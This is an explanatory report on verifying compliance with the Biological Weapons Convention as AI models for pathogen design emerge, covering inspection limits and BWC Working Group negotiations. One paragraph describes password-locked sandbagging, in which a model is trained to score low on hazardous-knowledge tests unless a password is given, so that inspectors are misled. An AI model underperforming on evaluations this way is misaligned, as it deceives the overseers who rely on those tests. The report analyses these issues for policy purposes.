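Computers are the easiest part of an AI programme to see. Large data centres need a great deal of power and cooling, so they are often visible in satellite images, and inspectors could count the specialised chips inside. But inspectors could tell from the equipment only how much computing a state can do, since the same chips can train a translation program or a model of viral evolution. Biological models may not need a large site. A specialised model might take 10^22 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for the Evo 2 genome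 model. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish that in about five weeks. It would fit in a cupboard and draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

Training data reveal more about a project's purpose. A vaccine project needs data on how viruses evade immunity, but its scientists would struggle to explain why they had measurements of how well a pathogen survives as an aerosol. Inspectors would still have to trust that the laboratory had shown them all the data, because a model doesn't contain a readable list of what its developers trained it on.

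Inspectors could also test the model by asking it to do tasks related to weapons and scoring the results. A high score would show what the model can do but not why the laboratory wanted it. A low score might be misleading, because developers can train a language model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge unless the prompt includes a password, as Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024. An inspector who didn't know the password could conclude that the model was harmless. Good tests are also dangerous, because an inspector from another country might learn from them how to design a better pathogen.

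The best evidence probably comes from the laboratory's physical work, because making and testing a design involves DNA orders, instructions to robots, deliveries of materials and animal experiments. If the team found that the laboratory had ordered a sequence its model had proposed for making a virus more lethal, the vaccine explanation would be much harder to believe. Inspectors could also take samples, which they can't do with a computer file. But a state could store finished designs for years before making anything, so an inspection during that time might find no physical evidence. It could also send the physical work to a laboratory in another country.

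### Why AI models are harder to check than warheads or uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that material cannot be in two places at once. They take what a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors need an explanation for a shortfall of that size. This kind of accounting doesn't work for an AI model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original untouched, so nothing would be missing from the inventory.

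Warheads are also easier to count than AI models. Under the expired New START treaty, inspectors could count the objects on the front of a missile while covers hid their design, and could be confident that each object was at most one warhead. The number of copies of an AI model is not a comparable measure of a weapons programme.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each declared model, a short code that software calculates from the model's file. They could use it to check whether a file was identical to the declared one, but changing a single number in the model would produce a completely different code. If a state altered its model slightly without affecting how it works, or trained it further on secret data, inspectors could not use the fingerprint to link the new version to the old one.

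Specialised models are even easier to conceal. ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein design tool, has fewer than two million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so its file is small enough to email. Even Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, would take up only about 80 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and inspectors could not search every drive in a country.

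Secrecy would limit what inspectors could see even at declared sites. A company's model weights can be its most valuable property, and a visitor who copied them would have the product. Defence laboratories worry that a list of their training data would reveal which threats they take seriously and which they cannot counter. The CWC lets inspected sites cover equipment, but this practice would be harder to apply to a model, because inspectors may need the same information to establish compliance that the owner wants to protect.

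### Technical proposals and their limits

Researchers have proposed ways to check AI training without exposing its secrets, mostly to enforce rules on very large models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that specialised chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched those records. Governments would also track sales of the chips so that nobody could secretly collect thousands of them. Shavit designed the system for training that uses large numbers of chips for a long time, so it would probably miss a run on eight chips.

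In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND, 2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including programmes to protect whistleblowers. If a state defeated one layer, another might still catch it. But they consider only AI work on thousands of high-end chips, and they acknowledge that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

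Inspectors could also test a model inside a sealed part of a chip that reveals only the score. This would hide the inspectors' questions from the developer and the model's weights from the inspectors. It would partly answer the objection about secrecy and keep dangerous answers from the inspectors. But both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China may not trust a seal designed by an American company. The chip also couldn't verify that the developer had supplied the model it actually uses.

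Smith and colleagues describe shared digital ledgers, which could protect the records that inspectors rely on. A ledger stores the time and digital fingerprint of each entry, so anyone with access can see if somebody changes it later. Researchers have built prototypes to manage nuclear safeguards information and resolve discrepancies in chemical trade records. A laboratory could use a ledger to log its training data and DNA orders as it creates them, which would make it harder to fabricate innocent-looking records before an inspection. But a ledger doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was made. Ledgers also depend on wide participation, and one that Maersk and IBM built for shipping failed partly because too few companies had reasons to join.

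These proposals would be most useful for an agreement on the largest general models. Much of the work that matters to the BWC is too small for them to detect, so checking the laboratories that turn designs into organisms is more promising there. Whistleblowers may be valuable in both cases, because even a small secret project needs people who know what it is for.

### The proposed BWC group on compliance and verification

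The BWC's members have not yet decided how to verify compliance, with or without AI. The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 proposed a further group, open to all members, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The measures should help detect and deter violations and provide credible evidence of whether a state is complying. The group would consider inspections and remote methods, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate allegations and a possible new organisation to run the system. It would also have to protect national security and commercial secrets.

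This part of the draft asks the group to study scientific developments that could affect verification or make new measures possible. That would cover AI as a tool, although this part does not mention AI. The draft also encourages members to organise voluntary trials with industry and send the results to the group.

According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), there was clear consensus in February that the 2027 review conference should create the group. Members disagree, however, about its mandate. The words "possible legally-binding measures" come from the 2022 review conference, which chose them to avoid deciding in advance whether the measures would be legally binding. Some delegations object to the word "possible" because they think a verification system can work only if it is legally binding. Others want to combine binding rules with voluntary ones. A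 Dutch diplomat consulted the delegations in February and concluded that the chair's original wording was still the best basis for further work, but the dispute continued in August, when the United States asked questions about that wording.

Voluntary measures could help somewhat with AI. A company might let outside experts test its biological model, or a government might invite visitors to a laboratory that uses one. But a state with a secret programme would decline to take part, so only a binding rule could give inspectors a right to see its computers and records.

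A second dispute was over which articles of the BWC the group should address. In February the United States proposed Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. This matters for AI because Article III, which bans helping another state acquire biological weapons, is the most likely to cover the transfer of a model.

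Delegations settled part of this dispute on 21 August 2026. An automatic transcript published by the United Nations shows the Dutch facilitator presenting three paragraphs modelled on Article I. The first covers prohibited activities, the second covers agents and toxins, including their quantities, and the third covers equipment and means of delivery. No delegation objected. Training a model to design a pathogen would fit best in the paragraph on activities, as part of developing a weapon. Sharing the model with another government would not fit easily into any of the three, so a delegation that wanted the group to study such transfers would have to rely on other wording in the mandate.

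CBW Events reports that almost all the paragraphs on what the group would discuss were provisionally agreed by the end of that day. India had also suggested that any verification arrangements should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all members. Equal treatment would be difficult to define for AI. A rule covering every developer of advanced biological models would formally apply to everyone equally, but most inspections would take place in a few countries.

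Even if members adopt the mandate, they will wait years for results. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would meet for about 20 days a year, work by consensus and normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Any binding agreement would then need ratification. Members could start the voluntary trials much sooner. A government could invite a team to inspect several projects at a laboratory that uses AI to design proteins, without telling the team which ones had a simulated hostile purpose. The organisers could then count how many of the hostile projects the team identified and how many innocent ones it accused, which would give the new group its first measured error rates.

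## Why agreement is hard to negotiate

The verification group, the science mechanism and the review of the reporting forms are all proposed in one draft report, and any single BWC member can block its adoption. The BWC Working Group has spent almost four years on that report. AI has been a minor subject in its sessions, but the group's record is the best guide to how a proposal on AI would fare. Most of the disputes holding up the report began before AI became an issue, and they would hold up a proposal on AI too.

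### From the 2022 mandate to the August 2026 draft

In December 2022 the ninth review conference ended a deadlock that began when the protocol talks collapsed in 2001. Members created the Working Group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects", according to the mandate quoted at the start of the BWC Working Group's draft report. An American statement, republished by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, welcomed the result as a step forward, though the result lacked some improvements the United States had proposed.

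Members had reached consensus at the conference partly by leaving out points they disagreed on, and those disagreements passed to the Working Group. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), drafters cut more and more detail from the paragraph on scientific advice during the conference's last week, until it contained little beyond a decision to develop a mechanism.

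The conference had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could. In 2024 many members wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two mechanisms, on science and on international cooperation, first. Russia ended that plan in December 2024 with a reading of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected. Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, set out their own reading in a working paper, but this made no difference because a special conference would also have needed consensus to achieve anything.

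The group was working through the chair's 29-page draft one paragraph at a time and had only reached page 21 when the session ended on 12 December 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the chair, Frederico Meyer, announced an extra session for February. The annual meeting of members then failed too. The 2022 conference had set aside three days a year for these meetings, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), but this one opened and closed on 15 December. Russia objected to how observers might take part, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and without agreed rules of procedure the members could not discuss anything of substance. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none openly supported Russia.

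The Working Group moved faster in 2026. Meyer and the convention's support unit have measured its progress by the share of the draft text that members have agreed on.

| Date | Share agreed | Kind of agreement counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Formal |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Formal and informal |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Formal and informal |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Formal |
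| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Formal and informal |

These percentages are a poor guide to whether the report will pass. Provisional agreement binds nobody, so 93.5% has no more legal force than 50%. The percentages also measure how much of the text is agreed, regardless of its importance. In several places the dispute is over just two words, "by consensus", which would decide whether one government can block the work of the new bodies.

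CBW Events reports that in August Meyer took three of the hardest subjects (the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and sanctions) out of the main discussion so that delegates could work on the rest. That was sensible, but it meant the percentage could rise without progress on any of the three. Even if the group adopts its report, delegates will probably reopen the text at the review conference that has to approve it.

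The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The annual meeting is due on 14–16 December and should set dates for the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic. But he warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they stood in 2021.

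### Consensus as a veto

Under the consensus rule, a government can oppose a text it dislikes by objecting to it or by taking up time. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation in December 2025. Richard Guthrie, who attended for CBW Events, could not tell whether it wanted a better report or was trying to use up the available time. Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. Iran had also weakened provisions at the 2016 and 2022 review conferences by withholding its consent.

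Both countries are often outnumbered, so they have good reason to defend the rule. On 21 August, a small group led by Pakistan proposed new wording to the plenary for a paragraph on the science mechanism. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Russia asked for square brackets around the entire paragraph because it touched on the principle of consensus. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus". Russia responded by asking to return to the chair's earlier text, and Pakistan withdrew its wording.

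Some delegations also defend consensus on principle, as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, and a weapons rule that powerful states have rejected may achieve little. The United States, too, has used the consensus rule to its advantage, in the protocol talks of 2001 and in the August 2026 dispute over regional and gender balance.

Meyer has tried a milder remedy, which Canada suggested in December 2025. If one delegation proposes an amendment and nobody else supports it, he drops the amendment. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told delegates. This saved time, but two governments can defeat the rule by supporting each other's amendments. Russian and Iranian ministers met a week before the August session and announced that they would cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC.

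### Accusations and mistrust

The governments that would have to believe one another's reports have accused one another of breaking the BWC. For years the US State Department has concluded in its compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia accuses the United States of military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine deny. In 2022 Russia took the accusation to a special consultative meeting of BWC members and then to the UN Security Council, where only Russia and China voted for an investigation, three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia's proposal on declaring overseas military laboratories stems from this dispute.

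Iran has a different grievance. Before the August session, it submitted a working paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, the only working paper submitted by then. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites the year before. Whatever Iran has or hasn't done in its laboratories, it may now hesitate to declare where they are, because an air force could use the list to choose targets.

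AI will probably make it easier to accuse a state of violating a treaty and harder for that state to answer. A state accused of hiding a fermenter can open the building to inspectors, but one accused of training a model on pathogen data can't prove that no copy of the model exists. A government that expects such accusations has a reason to resist any AI provision that its rivals could cite against it.

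### Article X and denied technology

Several importing countries, including Iran and Cuba, argue that economic sanctions (which diplomats call "unilateral coercive measures") and refused export licences break the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X. Exporting countries, including the United States and its European allies, want to keep the right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. They cite Article III, which forbids them to help others acquire one. In August, CBW Events called this probably the most challenging issue before the group and said delegations had held their positions for decades.

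On the last morning of the August session, delegates spent much of their time on the phrase "including inter alia Article 10". It appeared in a paragraph asking members to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the convention, which India and Norway had worked out in a small group. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the United States objected that naming Article X without Article III or VII (on helping victims of an attack) would unbalance the text. France, Germany, Japan, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also wanted to refer only to the convention as a whole. Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China wanted to keep the phrase because the section was about cooperation. India pointed out that everyone in the small group had been able to accept it.

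The United States then offered to accept the reference to Article X if members added a paragraph encouraging assistance to carry out all the articles, including Article III. Cuba replied that this would open a Pandora's box, and China saw no direct link between the two articles. Iran proposed a paragraph from the 2011 review conference against using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. By the end of the day, members had agreed to recall earlier understandings on restrictions and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development, but they had not settled the reference to Article X.

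As Meyer pointed out, the reference to Article X would change very little in law, since the convention includes the article whether or not a sentence names it. Delegations fought over the reference because they expect to quote the text later. An importer that could not buy a DNA synthesiser would cite Article X, and the exporter would cite Article III. A paragraph on restricting AI models would start the same argument, and importing countries would ask for a matching promise to share the models.

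### Binding rules, money and small delegations

China called for a legally binding protocol to the BWC with an effective verification mechanism in a November 2025 policy paper. Russia and Iran have also long argued for binding verification, but the United States remains wary of it. In reports for CBW Events, Guthrie notes that it would be odd for states that once refused other measures because verification was missing to now block a report that puts it back on the agenda. One possible explanation is that a government gives up nothing by demanding a binding protocol if it expects the United States to refuse one, and it can reject weaker measures as inadequate in the meantime.

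Even willing governments would start from a 1993 study, the last thorough technical review of how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In that study, government experts identified 21 possible measures. In December 2025 some delegates estimated that a new BWC organisation would take a decade or more to set up, even if negotiations began at once.

The sums in dispute are small. The support unit estimated that the proposed verification group would cost about 600,000 dollars a year for 20 days of meetings. That is roughly 30% of the convention's present budget, which implies a total of about two million dollars. Guthrie estimates that the first package of measures would cost two to three times the current budget. But many finance ministries apply a zero-growth rule to every international body, however small, and their diplomats in Geneva cannot override it.

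Members disagree even more about who should pay for international cooperation. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said its financial regulations make voluntary payments difficult, but that it could pay a fixed share. On the first day of the August session, the Netherlands argued for accepting money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, and warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India pointed out that members had already moved from compulsory to voluntary contributions to try to reach consensus. The next day the United States objected to wording that would allow donors that are not parties, but did not make its reasons clear.

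Small delegations also struggle to keep up. Meyer had five small groups negotiating in August, and several countries had only one person available most of the time. Even Australia, a wealthy country, said it could not be "in all rooms at once" and needed time to study a text on the reporting forms. It did not oppose the text, and agreed to it later that afternoon. Spain missed the talks on gender balance because it was in other meetings. Donors helped by paying for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. But a lone diplomat who has to judge a paragraph on AI model weights between two other meetings will probably ask for more time or adopt a larger neighbour's position.

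### What AI adds

A government that wanted AI in the text would first have to overcome reluctance to name any technology. According to CBW Events, several delegates argued in August 2025 that the draft should be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date. The convention itself is a good precedent for this, because it has lasted fifty years without listing technologies.

The next problem would be agreeing on a definition of AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a widely copied definition of an AI system, but it covers spam filters as well as protein design tools. A weapons treaty needs a narrower definition, and governments would disagree about it even if their scientists agreed, because the choice would affect some countries much more than others. A threshold based on computing power would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, while one based on biological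 training data would cover university laboratories in dozens of countries.

Some might argue that AI belongs in another forum. In December 2025 Iran said that developments in biology with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC because the CWC covers them. Guthrie warned that if CWC members reasoned the same way about biology, anything that substantially involved both biology and chemistry would fall under neither treaty. A delegation could make a similar argument about software that designs pathogens, and propose leaving it to an AI forum that has no mandate for weapons.

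Commercial secrecy makes negotiation hard, as well as inspection. The people who know most about the leading models' capabilities work for the companies that build them. A company may show its test results to its own government, but it has little reason to show them to a meeting that includes its competitors' governments. Companies and research institutes can also attend BWC meetings only as observers, so Russia's objections to observers speaking would prevent some of the people delegates most need to hear from speaking. Governments also have secrets to protect. When President Trump proposed his AI verification system, Guthrie asked whether states would train it on classified information that might then leak, and whether members would trust results that nobody could explain.

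No BWC member can openly defend using AI to make biological weapons, since all of them have renounced those weapons. Their concern about military advantage is about related uses of AI. Defence laboratories use biological models to prepare defences against attacks, and armed forces want general models for intelligence and planning. A defence ministry may fear that inspectors who can ask about one model will go on to ask about the others. American and Chinese officials also have to consider whether a restriction would slow their own country more than the other.

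Access to AI is already part of the dispute over sanctions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Diplomats also use the phrase "unilateral coercive measures" in the Article X dispute. To a country that cannot build advanced AI models or buy the chips to run them, a new control on AI may look like a way for the leading AI countries to protect their position. It also has a strong interest in controls, because it would be at least as exposed to an engineered epidemic as those countries and might have fewer vaccines. Its diplomats are more likely to support a rule that comes with access to defensive tools.

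### Washington and Beijing on AI governance

On 24 September 2025, the day after Trump promised an AI system to verify the BWC, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible, since the administration was willing to use AI to enforce a weapons treaty but did not want an international body to make rules for AI. A BWC paragraph asking governments to test their developers' models would come close to what Kratsios rejected. Supporters would have to present it as a biosecurity measure and leave enforcement to each government.

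China has taken nearly the opposite position in public. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and it supports a binding BWC protocol. This suits its interests, because developing countries tend to share its complaints about export controls and have many votes in bodies open to all states. It also hasn't had to show how much inspection of its own laboratories it would accept, because American opposition has blocked a protocol.

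The United States and China nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met. The United States called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That same week, the United States had opposed a global AI regulator at the Security Council. Washington seems willing to discuss AI with its main rival as long as the talks don't create an institution.

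If American and Chinese officials agreed on a sentence about AI and biological weapons and submitted it together in Geneva, they would remove the two most important objections, since the leading AI developers are in their countries. Russia or Iran could still block the sentence, though they would find it awkward to oppose both countries. Other members might also resent a text that two powers had written without them.

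### Voting, coalitions and other forums

The most direct way around a veto is to vote, as CWC members did in 2021 on sedative aerosols. The rules of past BWC review conferences allow a vote as a last resort, so members could in principle outvote one or two governments. But each conference must first adopt its rules, and Russia has used that step to stop proceedings at three annual meetings. In December 2025 a delegation suggested fixing the rules for all future conferences, which would prevent such blocking, but that change would itself need consensus.

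Western governments might also regret a change to voting. Most BWC members are developing countries, and a majority could adopt stronger language on sanctions and technology transfer than the United States or the EU would accept. The positions of Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August suggest that this outcome is not certain. For AI, the larger drawback is that a text adopted by outvoting the United States or China would lack the support of a government whose cooperation it needs.

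A coalition of willing states avoids the veto by leaving out those who would use it. The United States did this with its 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The 39 countries that backed a special conference could set up a scientific panel on AI and biology in the same way, pay for it themselves and publish its findings. They could start within months and write in more detail than all 189 BWC members would accept. But they would have no access to laboratories in countries that stayed out, and opponents could accuse them of abandoning the BWC. The coalition could limit this damage by letting any BWC member join later and sending its results to the whole membership.

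According to CBW Events, some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious candidate. It bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and has no counterpart to Article X, so its parties would not have to balance every security measure with one on cooperation. Investigations of alleged attacks, and the scientific advice they require, would fit within the Protocol. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for such investigations, which any UN member can request and no state can veto.

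However, the protocol covers only use. It would help to establish whether somebody had released an AI-designed pathogen, but it does not prohibit designing, making or stockpiling one. It also has no review conferences or staff, so its parties would have to build the institutions that the BWC lacks. Many developing countries would oppose the move because they would lose the forum where they can press their claims under Article X, although that same loss makes the move attractive to others.

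Governments can also act alone. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for other countries, and the BWC opened for signature less than three years later. A government could now pledge never to train or share a model for a purpose the BWC bans, and publish a list of the AI projects in its biodefence programme. It could withdraw the pledge at any time, though, and rivals might not believe it. Nixon's decision helped bring about the BWC, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.
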